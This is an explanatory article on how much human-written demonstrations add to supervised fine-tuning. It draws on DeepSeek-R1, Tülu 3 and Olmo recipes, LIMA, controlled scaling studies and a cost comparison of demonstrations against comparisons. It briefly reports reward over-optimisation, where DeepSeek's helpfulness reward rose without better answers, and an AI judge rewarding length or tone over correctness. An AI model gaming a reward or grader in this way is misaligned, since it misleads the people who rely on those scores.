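DeepSeek argues that demonstrations might have held the model back. People's written solutions often leave out the moments when the writer checks a step or gives up on an idea, so a model that copies them doesn't learn to do these things. This is plausible for ordinary solutions, but DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results don't test it, because they include no model that learned from people's solutions before reinforcement learning. The results also don't cover solutions in which a mathematician writes down every false start.

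R1-Zero also learned from human reasoning, during pretraining. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible attempts. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without demonstrations in post-training if it has seen enough worked reasoning in pretraining and has problems with checkable answers. Providing such problems still takes human effort. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, included 26,000 mathematics questions, 25,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

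### What the cold start repaired

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output was unpleasant to read and mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning. It was also weak at writing and general questions. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the same pretrained model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples, called a cold-start set, before reinforcement learning.

People wrote very little of it from scratch. DeepSeek made it in several steps.

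1. The team collected thousands of varied reasoning problems, and R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each.
2. Automatic checks kept the solutions that had a correct final answer and a readable format.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used these rewritten examples as a pattern for the rest, and DeepSeek's own V3 model translated any reasoning that was in the wrong language and wrote a clear final solution.
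5. People checked the results.

Under the grades of human involvement described earlier, the annotators' work is mostly editing. They contributed the writing style for mathematics that R1-Zero had already generated. DeepSeek doesn't report how many examples the annotators rewrote themselves.

DeepSeek says the purpose was mainly to make the product more appealing. Users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking, so R1 often uses "I" where R1-Zero preferred "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects choices by the company's engineers.

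*DeepSeek-R1* gives the size of the set as "thousands," while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it at more than 100,000. DeepSeek's own figure is the better guide, especially since the company blames some of the resulting model's weaknesses on the set's small size.

DeepSeek published scores for the model after each stage. The second column below is the pretrained model after SFT on the cold-start set alone.

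| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

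The model with the cold start followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics and science. The two models were trained separately from the same pretrained model, so nothing R1-Zero had learned was lost, although DeepSeek calls the lower scores a degradation. The pretrained model is a better baseline for the cold-start model. R1-Zero's first AIME score, before reinforcement learning, was 15.6. If that is a fair estimate for the pretrained model, a few thousand examples raised the score by 43 points, about 70 percent of the gain R1-Zero made through reinforcement learning.

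This may be the strongest published evidence that a few thousand examples can be valuable, but people wrote almost none of the reasoning in them. The examples were valuable because R1-Zero had first learned how to solve the problems, which took a great deal of compute. A few thousand ordinary textbook solutions might have helped much less.

Reinforcement learning then brought the AIME score back up to R1-Zero's level. But the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese high-school competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cold start may have had a lasting negative effect on those two scores. The reward DeepSeek added for sticking to one language may also have lowered them, since it slightly reduced performance in DeepSeek's separate tests. The scores published for each stage don't separate the two effects.

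### The 800,000 examples that followed

After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek built a much larger SFT set of 804,745 examples. They average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. The set has 63 times as many examples as InstructGPT's training set, but thousands of times as many tokens because each example may include pages of reasoning.

About 600,000 examples were correct solutions that DeepSeek collected from the latest model by rejection sampling, using V3 to judge those that a simple rule could not check. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained very long paragraphs.

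The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data for these, and for some tasks had V3 write out its reasoning before the answer. Annotators checked the accuracy of this material. The company also says it used human annotation to create supervised data for tasks that had no reliable reward, such as writing. It doesn't say how many of these answers people wrote. Since the reasoning examples came from the model, the human-written share can't be much above a quarter and may be far lower.

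Models also made most of the judgments in the last stage. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It used this reward in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training with it raised the reward without improving the answers. Even so, the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during this stage.

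DeepSeek thus involved people most in the tasks that a rule can't check. It concludes that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power matter more for reasoning than large-scale human annotation. Its results support this for mathematics and programming. For writing, the company describes the lack of a reliable reward as an open problem, so R1 is weak evidence that human answers have lost their value there.

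### Later open recipes

Ai2 reused Tülu 3's data for its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 939,104 prompts for two of the OLMo 2 assistants, 240 fewer than in Tülu 3. Tülu 3's 24 hardcoded prompts, with their repeats, made up 240 examples, so Ai2 probably dropped those and kept the rest. If so, the human-written share was still 1.8 percent.

For two other OLMo 2 models, the team filtered out synthetic instructions that mentioned a cutoff date, because it had noticed that these were associated with problems such as inventing a cutoff date or opening with "As an AI language model." Model-written data can therefore contain flaws, just as data from careless human labelers can, and a developer may have to look for them in the trained model's behavior.

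Olmo 3 followed in late 2025, with separate versions for ordinary chat and for long reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused its post-training data, puts the chat version's SFT set at about 2.1 million examples. The study lists 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant, the same number as in Tülu 3, and 69 hardcoded ones. Because the total grew, OpenAssistant's share fell from 0.76 to 0.34 percent. WildChat, which pairs users' prompts with models' answers, tripled to 302,406 examples, and Ai2 added 227,579 examples of tool use.

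*Olmo 3* (2025) explains that for the reasoning version, Ai2 collected prompts from other open projects, filtered them heavily and had models generate new chains of reasoning. After SFT on these, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 percent on AIME 2024. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised that to 76.8, and a longer run of reinforcement learning raised it to 80.6. The later stages improved the score much more on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.0 after SFT to 68.1 at the end.

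R1 needed a cold start because DeepSeek had no suitable teacher except R1-Zero. Once strong reasoning models were public, other developers could train on their reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many models are now trained first on heavily filtered reasoning from existing models and then with reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow much the same recipe as R1. Smaller Qwen 3 models learned from the largest one. The Olmo 3 team believes this is the main reason those smaller models have more factual knowledge than its own 7-billion-parameter model.

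| Recipe | SFT examples | What the developer discloses about human-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 1 million | About 10,000 "human-annotated" examples, plus public datasets; no count of written answers |
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 16,872, or 1.8 percent; 12.4 percent with Aya and 22 percent with FLAN |
| OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) | 939,104 | Apparently Tülu 3's data without the hardcoded examples |
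| Ling | One to two million, then expanded by models | Some human annotations in the starting set; no number |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | None used in post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1, cold start | Thousands | Reasoning by R1-Zero; people rewrote some of it, but no number |
| DeepSeek-R1, main set | 804,745 | Reasoning by models; no number for the other tasks |
| Olmo 3, chat version | About 2.1 million | At least the 7,132 OpenAssistant examples |
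| Olmo 3, reasoning version | A separate set | Models wrote the reasoning |

The percentages in the last column are hard to compare because developers count different things. NVIDIA's 10,000 examples for Nemotron may include answers that people only selected, while Tülu 3's 16,872 leave out every answer that people wrote for an older research dataset. Ai2 released Tülu 3's data, so readers can recount it using another definition. They can't make even a rough count from the developers' descriptions of Nemotron's 10,000 examples, Ling's starting set or the general part of R1's data.

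## What controlled experiments say about adding more demonstrations

None of the open recipes includes a test of how the same model would have done with twice as many human demonstrations. Researchers have studied such questions mostly on smaller models. They train the same model on datasets of different sizes, or on different answers to the same prompts, and compare the results.

### What one more demonstration is worth

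Let $Q(n)$ be a model's quality after SFT on $n$ demonstrations, on a fixed measure such as the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. The marginal value of the next demonstration is

$$
\mathrm{MV}(n)=Q(n+1)-Q(n)
$$

with the pretrained model, the existing prompts and all other training data held fixed.

People also use "value" for other quantities. The total value of the set is $Q(n)-Q(0)$, what the developer would lose by dropping the whole set. The average value is that total divided by $n$. Value per dollar is the marginal value divided by the demonstration's price, so a specialist's $100 answer has to help ten times as much as a $10 answer to have the same value per dollar.

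These quantities can be far apart. Take the curve

$$
Q(n)=Q_{\max}-a\,n^{-b}
$$

with $Q_{\max}=70$, $a=300$ and $b=0.5$. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real model. Suppose also that the pretrained model scores 20 without any demonstrations, and that the curve applies after the first few dozen.

| Change in the set | Change in score | Gain | Gain per added demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
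| 1,000 to 2,000 | 60.5 to 63.3 | 2.8 | 0.0028 |
| 13,000 to 26,000 | 67.4 to 68.1 | 0.8 | 0.00006 |

The second doubling takes 13 times as many new demonstrations and brings about a quarter of the gain, so each new one adds about a forty-seventh as much. Without any of the 13,000 demonstrations, the score falls from 67.4 to 20. They therefore add an average of 0.0036 points each, while the next one adds about 0.0001. Two developers could both be right about these results if one called demonstrations essential and the other refused to buy any more.

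No experiment can detect a gain of 0.0001 points when changing only the random seed can move a model's average score by 0.3 points, as it did for Tülu 3. Researchers therefore add hundreds or thousands of examples at a time and can report only the average effect of the whole addition.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known case for small sets is LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues built from Meta's LLaMA 65B in 2023. They took 750 of its 1,000 training examples from online forums and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a research collection, editing some of those slightly. Strictly, only the 200 are human demonstrations, since people wrote the forum answers for other readers.

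LIMA's training set is small in number of examples but not in total length. The average lengths Zhou and colleagues report imply about 685,000 answer tokens before the longest texts were trimmed, compared with about 555,000 in InstructGPT's SFT training data. More than half of the 685,000 tokens come from the 200 wikiHow articles.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same pretrained model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples whose prompts and answers were written by GPT-3.5. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked.

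That comparison changes the source, style and number of examples all at once. To separate their effects, the team ran further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** 2,000 examples from the forum site Stack Exchange, filtered for quality and style, scored about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** The filtered Stack Exchange examples also did significantly better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were well written but all answered "how to" questions.
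- **Quantity:** Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold made no visible difference.

The quantity test is good evidence that training a small model on more answers from one site does little to raise its helpfulness grade. It gives no evidence about skills that ChatGPT didn't grade, such as calculating correctly.

In another experiment, adding 30 examples of a new kind helped a great deal. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and the model lost track within three exchanges in six of ten test chats. The team added 30 conversations, ten of its own and 20 edited from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. The test was small and the researchers graded their own model, but the change is too large to be chance. At about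 the same set size, thousands more examples of a familiar kind had made no difference, so a curve $Q(n)$ describes the effect of adding only one particular kind of example.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, later fine-tuned pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Averaged over 12 tests, LIMA's data gave no substantial gain over 1,000 examples from Alpaca or UltraChat, both model-written sets. This weakens the idea that careful curation makes a dataset better for everything. It doesn't contradict the crowd workers' preferences, because many of the tests cover mathematics, programming and knowledge.

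Harada and colleagues also compared 1,000 with 20,000 examples on three models and report that the larger sets moved the models "only slightly." They measured this movement on a map of the probabilities the models assign to text, so the models stayed similar by that measure but may still have differed in quality.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (post-training) teaches it which format to use with people. If so, they argue, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

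The hypothesis about where abilities come from could be true even if the conclusion about how many examples a developer needs is false, and vice versa. A model might have the knowledge to solve a problem and still need thousands of examples to learn to use it reliably. A thousand examples might also be enough for pleasant conversation even if a hundred thousand would teach new skills.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have made the hypothesis too easy to attack. It proposes a definition based on how long a program must be to reach a given level of performance on a task with the model's help. The post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B needed much shorter programs than the pretrained versions to reach the same strong performance. This fits the view that post-training makes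 existing abilities easier to use, but it doesn't show how many demonstrations that takes.

### Format comes early, skill comes later

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured conversation, mathematics and programming separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets, using from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. They tested general conversation with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades responses to two-turn requests. This ability appeared at around 1,000 examples and then improved slowly. Mathematics kept improving with more data at every model size. Programming was erratic in the two smaller models and improved steadily only in the largest.

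The conversation data came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, so the curve for general ability shows the effect of adding model-written answers. The results support LIMA's finding for chat but suggest that it doesn't extend to mathematics.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fitted curves to such results. (Raghavendra later led the study that split a budget between demonstrations and comparisons.) They fine-tuned pretrained models on one task at a time, starting with 100 examples and going up to as many as 15,000, and found that the score $P$ roughly followed

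$$
P=a\,D^{1/b}
$$

where $D$ is the number of examples. Doubling $D$ multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, so their published coefficients give the gain from each doubling.

| Test and training set | Largest set | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 9.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Questions that need two facts (SubQA) | 2,700 | 9.3% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
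| Programming (StarCoder data) | 10,000 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Exact instructions (Conifer) | 5,000 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Exact instructions (Dolly) | 15,000 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

These are percentages of the current score. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, the fitted score rises from 48.0 at 1,000 examples to 52.5 at 2,000, and from 57.0 at 3,750 to 62.4 at 7,500. The later doubling adds slightly more points but takes nearly four times as many additional examples. Unlike the illustrative curve above, this one has no ceiling. It would pass 100 percent at about 280,000 examples, so actual scores must level off somewhere beyond the data.

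Dolly is the closest of these sets to InstructGPT's, because people wrote its roughly 15,000 prompts and answers to train an assistant. On Dolly's curve, Llama 3 8B scores 42.9 on IFEval with 1,000 demonstrations and 48.8 with 15,000. At 15,000, one more demonstration adds about 0.00015 points. This may be the nearest thing to a published estimate of the marginal value of a human demonstration at the size of InstructGPT's set. But it applies to only one model and one test, and Dolly's prompts seldom resemble the exact instructions that IFEval uses.

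Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort Llama 3's wrong answers by type of mistake. After 100 examples, Llama 3 had mostly learned the expected answer layout. Its reasoning mistakes kept declining as examples were added, up to the full training sets, an improvement that a developer checking only the layout would have missed.

The choice of judge can hide this difference. The team trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5 percent. When GPT-4o judged which copy's answers were better, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24 percent of the time.

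LIMA's answers are long and conversational, and GSM8K's are terse, so GPT-4o may have been rewarding length, tone or both. The experiment doesn't separate them. GPT-4o's judgment was not always this poor, since it favored the more accurate model 57 percent to 20 on the questions that need two facts. Still, a curve based on such a judge could flatten at 1,000 examples while the model's mathematics kept improving.

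SFT can also teach some new facts, which is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining. The model then answered 65 percent of direct questions about them correctly, or 81 percent if it had first been trained to answer questions in steps. It still made up details about the events.

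Teaching a model a skill doesn't always take a large set of examples. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on 817 selected reasoning examples outperformed others fine-tuned on more than 100,000. When the researchers sorted worked solutions into five levels of quality, models trained on the better levels scored higher. These results revise the earlier view that mathematics needed more data than conversation. But the larger sets were not expanded versions of LIMO's, so it's unclear how much another 817 equally good examples would have added.

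### Whether more examples bring new prompts

A larger set usually has more varied prompts as well as more answers. The extra examples in LIMA's quantity test came from a single site, whereas its 30 conversations were a new type of prompt. This difference in variety may explain the conflicting results better than any difference in method.

The two sets for exact instructions in the table above show how much the type of prompt can matter. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints, like those in the IFEval test, while a typical Dolly prompt is "How do I start running?" With 5,000 examples of each, the fitted scores for Llama 3 8B are about 64 with Conifer and 46 with Dolly. If the fitted Dolly curve continued, it would take about four million Dolly examples to reach 64. Such an extrapolation is unreliable, but it suggests that a developer who wants a model to obey constraints should change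 the type of prompt before buying more examples of the same type.

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written prompts with model-written ones. The human prompts were opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, which a strong model then answered. The model-written prompts came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the prompts and the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on 49,052 examples with human prompts, and 5.61 after training on the same number with Magpie's prompts. The same model wrote the answers for both sets. With a different model writing the answers and 200,000 examples in each set, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

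Ma and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the prompts. Part of it may come from selection, since for the smaller comparison they kept only the 11 percent of their own examples that a model rated highest. Even so, the gap is more than half a point, which is large compared with the spread of about 0.1 between repeated runs of the test. This suggests that human work can remain useful in SFT even after models start writing the answers.

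The same study casts doubt on the idea that chat performance stops improving at 1,000 examples. With answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the score rose from 6.20 at 49,052 examples to 6.54 at 300,000 and 6.82 at 453,055. But with answers from Google's smaller Gemma 2 27B, the score was 6.50 with the best 200,000 examples and 6.40 with all 453,671. The smaller sets also had better examples on average, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of quantity. Still, a set of this size can be worth enlarging with one teacher model's answers and not with another's.

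*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) similarly argues that the size of an instruction set is a poor measure of what it adds, because the model has already learned so much in pretraining. The study finds that performance has a strong positive correlation with both the set's coverage of different instructions and the depth of information in them. For a single narrow task, there may be little left to cover after a few hundred examples. In *SFT-TA* (2025), models trained to find themes in texts improved most between 100 and 300 examples and only slightly between 300 and 900.

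### A person's answer against a model's

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, ran the training comparison missing from Meta's check of Llama 2. They took questions with human-written worked answers from research datasets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then fine-tuned two small assistants on each set of answers. The results for Mistral 7B, with 1,000 questions per dataset, were as follows.

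| Test | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 |
| MATH, algebra problems | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 |

In mathematics, training on a thousand human answers raised the score by about two points, while training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions raised it by 12 to 18. Training on human answers could also damage other skills. Training Mistral on people's explanations for the common-sense questions lowered its GSM8K score from 41.3 to 25.8, while training it on GPT-4's explanations raised the score to 46.2.

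The extra steps GPT-4 writes out don't seem to fully explain this result. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for even more detailed solutions to the algebra problems, the average length rose from 327 to 452 tokens, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 23.9. They think it also matters how familiar the answers are to the model being trained. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to a text, and found that the small models had much lower perplexity on answers by other models than on answers by people. Harada and colleagues later found that datasets with lower perplexity for the pretrained model generally led to larger gains.

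Many of the tokens in a labeler's answer that the model would rarely have written are matters of style, such as an abrupt layout or an unusual turn of phrase. Training on them changes the model a lot without teaching it any mathematics.

Ren and colleagues' results don't support a general conclusion about human writers, because the human answers came from research datasets, where a solution may be a terse string of equations, and both models had already been through post-training. A paid labeler writing demonstrations for an assistant would probably have written answers closer to GPT-4's style.

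Two papers from 2025 mostly agree with them. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* repeats the comparison and reports 44.3 percent on GSM8K after training on human solutions and 61.7 percent after training on GPT-4's. On some multiple-choice tests, however, training on the correct choice alone worked better than training on GPT-4's answers. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, the scores were 77.2 percent with the correct choice alone and 66.2 percent with GPT-4's answers. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* finds that model-written solutions gave results competitive with human-written solutions to the same programming problems, even though the tests used to check the model's code are imperfect.

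Replacing all human data can still hurt performance. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on eight datasets for checking claims or answering questions about a text. They kept the number of examples constant and gradually replaced the human ones with examples from GPT-3.5. On almost all the datasets, performance barely fell until 90 percent of the examples were synthetic, then dropped considerably as the last 10 percent were replaced. Including just 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably led to better performance than using a fully synthetic set.

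Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match the benefit of human ones. On WANLI, a set of claims to check, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding 17,671 synthetic ones on average, or about 88 per human example. At that ratio, human examples are the better purchase if each costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. They give the ratio as 73 and reverse the condition, apparently by mistake. On FEVER, another set of claims, the median was only 237 synthetic examples for the 200 human ones.

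Such estimates are fragile. Ashok and May fit a curve in which the score rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples, and use it to find how many would match the human data. When the curve is nearly flat, a tiny change in score changes that number enormously. This is why their average for a set of questions on fairy tales is about 282,000. They advise against taking these figures literally.

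Ren and colleagues' results may differ from Ashok and May's because the experiments replaced different things. Ren and colleagues kept the human questions and changed only the answers. Ashok and May's synthetic examples also had model-written claims and questions, while all their tests used human-written ones. The 125 human examples may have shown the model what people's questions and expected answers look like, something models learn quickly. Quirks shared by the training and test data don't fully explain the results, because models trained on synthetic data also did worse on claims from a different dataset. Either way, the first few human examples helped far more than the next few thousand.

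### When more examples make a model worse

Adding more demonstrations can make a model worse. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on sets of 60 to 1,920 examples, then tested what they knew. Scores peaked at 240 examples and often fell significantly with more. With 1,920 examples, scores depended heavily on how well the model knew the facts in the examples before fine-tuning.

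Dong and colleagues found a related conflict between skills. Training on small samples of mathematics, programming and conversation together usually produced better results in each skill than training on that skill's sample alone, but combining the full sets produced worse results than training on each separately. An additional programming example could therefore help mathematics in a small set and hurt it in a large one.

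Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, derive such a decline mathematically. In place of a language model, they analyze a very simple transformer that has to work out the hidden weights of a linear equation from examples of its inputs and outputs. In one simulation the inputs vary in 400 directions, and pretraining has covered 200 of them poorly. SFT then shows the model worked sequences of steps toward the right weights. In simplified notation, the model's main matrix after SFT is

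$$
V_{*}=V_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,P+V_{0}\,(I-P)
$$

where $V_0$ is the matrix from pretraining, $V_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the one that fits the SFT examples, and $P$ picks out the directions those examples cover. SFT overwrites what pretraining taught in the covered directions and leaves the others alone.

If the examples lie only in the 200 neglected directions, overwriting improves the model. These are also the examples on which the pretrained model makes its largest errors, so Javanmard and colleagues conclude that SFT data should be hard for the model. If the examples also vary slightly in the other directions, SFT replaces good estimates with ones based on much less data. In simulations with this interference, the error fell as they added examples, then rose to a peak at about 400. With strong interference, the error never fell back to its earlier minimum. A GPT-2-style model with 9.5 million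 parameters showed a similar turning point on the same kind of task.

The mechanism is plausible for assistants, and it fits the observation that SFT made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension. But a developer can't use it to work out whether 13,000 demonstrations are too many or too few, because the peak depends on the number of directions in the inputs, and nobody knows the corresponding number for requests to an assistant.

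The advice to choose hard examples may be compatible with the finding that familiar text works better, because a problem can be hard for a model even when the solution uses wording the model is likely to produce. DeepSeek's cold-start set, for example, paired reasoning problems with solutions by an earlier version of the model. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), the useful problems for a given model are those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a set that was hard in 2023 may be too easy for a current model.

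### From small open models to production models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and production models are generally much more capable. On the fitted mathematics curves for Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 70B reaches 53 percent with 100 examples, while Llama 3 8B needs about 2,500 to reach the same score. A stronger pretrained model evidently needs fewer examples to reach a given score, but it can still gain as much from additional ones. Both models gain about six points when the number of examples rises from 3,750 to 7,500.

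Production developers also train one model for many tasks, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues trained for one task at a time and acknowledge that they don't know how gains on one would affect the others. Dong and colleagues' experiments with mixed datasets suggest that the effects could be harmful when the datasets are large. But conflict is not inevitable, since Tülu 3's average score kept rising up to its full 939,344 examples.

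Most production pipelines follow SFT with reinforcement learning, but none of the experiments on set size did. Reinforcement learning could make extra demonstrations less valuable by teaching the same behavior. It could also make them more valuable if they enable the model to produce an occasional good answer that a reward can reinforce.

Small tests also miss rare failures, which matter a lot in a product with millions of users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than production models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can lead to a weak answer. Suppose more demonstrations would cut a model's failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. Researchers would need about 2,300 test prompts for each version of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level, and LIMA's main comparison had 300.

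Some patterns have appeared across several model families and are likely to hold for others. Models learn the form of an answer before they learn to get hard answers right, and examples of a new kind help more than additional examples of the same kind. The specific numbers, such as 1,000 examples for conversation or 240 for factual knowledge, depend on the model, the data and the test, so they are poor guides to how many demonstrations a production model needs.

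The comparisons between human and model answers mostly use school mathematics, short programs and common-sense questions, which leading models now answer very well. They don't include specialists' answers to problems that the best available teacher model gets wrong, which is where human writers should have the greatest advantage.

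## Whether developers' choices show that extra demonstrations are worth little

None of the experiments doubled the number of human demonstrations behind a production model, so people often judge the value of extra demonstrations by what developers do. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2, then had models write most of Llama 3's answers. Ai2, NVIDIA and DeepSeek used few human-written answers or didn't say how many. People argue that these developers would have bought more demonstrations if the extra ones were worth much.

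Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it works out what buyers value from what they buy. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers want better models and can pay for data.
2. They stopped collecting written answers, or collected far fewer.
3. They would have continued if one more answer had been worth more to them than it cost.
4. So one more answer was worth less to them than it cost.

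The third premise, which people usually leave out, is that developers knew roughly what another answer was worth. Meta's published evidence on this was a comparison of 180 pairs of answers. Developers also read one another's papers, so several similar recipes may reflect one team's judgment rather than several independent tests. Not all of them could pay as much as Meta. Ai2 is a nonprofit, and it took nearly all of Tülu 3's human demonstrations from data that other groups had already collected.

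### Four conclusions people draw

The premises support the conclusion that extra demonstrations were worth little relative to their price. This applies only to demonstrations of the kind the developer could buy at the time, added to those it already had.

Developers' choices don't show that the extra demonstrations had almost no value. If a demonstration costs $15 and adds $10 to the product's value, a sensible developer won't buy it. But a thousand such demonstrations could be worth close to $10,000 to a developer who got them for free.

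The first few thousand demonstrations may still have been important. Meta had already paid for 27,540 when it decided to stop collecting them, and the experiments suggest that early examples improve a model much more than later ones.

The developers' choices suggest that human judgment is still needed. After Meta stopped buying demonstrations for Llama 2, it bought more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

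### What the same money would have bought

A developer that turns down another demonstration can spend the money on something else. Let $v_d$ be the improvement from one more demonstration and $c_d$ its cost, with $v_c$ and $c_c$ for a comparison. Comparisons are the better purchase when

$$
\frac{v_c}{c_c} > \frac{v_d}{c_d}
$$

This can be true even if $v_d$ is large.

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at $1 to more than $10, and a model's judgment at less than a cent. Written answers vary too much in length and difficulty to have a standard price, so their cost is easier to estimate from wages. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("What doctors and lawyers earn from training AI") that the average AI trainer makes $31 an hour. The average is $111 at Mercor, a company that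 hires professionals to produce training data. Both figures come from Mercor. The times in this budget are assumptions.

| Work | Assumed time | Wage cost | Number for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist writes an answer | 30 minutes | $15.50 | 6,450 |
| Generalist compares two answers | 6 minutes | $3.10 | 32,300 |
| Specialist writes an answer | 2 hours | $222 | 450 |
| Specialist compares two answers | 15 minutes | $27.75 | 3,600 |

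At these prices, a generalist's demonstration has to improve the model five times as much as a comparison to be equally good value, and a specialist's has to improve it eight times as much. Whether either does depends on how much of each kind of data the developer already has.

Suppose Meta had $100,000 left after finishing Llama 2-Chat. It could have added 23 percent to its demonstrations or 2 percent to its comparisons. If every doubling of a dataset brings a fixed gain, which is a rough approximation, the two purchases amount to these fractions of a doubling:

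$$
\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{6{,}450}{27{,}540}\right)\approx 0.30
\qquad
\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{32{,}300}{1{,}418{,}091}\right)\approx 0.03
$$

Buying the comparisons would then be better only if doubling them helped at least about nine times as much as doubling the demonstrations. However, old comparisons become less useful as the assistant changes. If only the last batch of 249,356 was still useful, the new comparisons would amount to 0.18 of a doubling, and the required ratio would fall from about nine to less than two.

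When Meta switched from buying written answers to buying comparisons, it had very few of them. The first batch contained 5,561, and doubling it would have cost about $17,000 at the assumed price. Meta's decision to start buying comparisons was therefore easy, but its never going back to written answers is harder to justify from what it has published.

Developers can now also get answers from a model. If each costs a cent, which is about what Lambert gives for a model's judgment, a developer could buy 1,550 of them for the price of one answer from a generalist. In one of their tests, Ashok and May estimated very roughly that a human example was worth 88 synthetic ones. At these prices, a human answer worth 88 synthetic ones would be a poor purchase, though far from worthless. The calculation changes if the model can't produce a good answer at any price.

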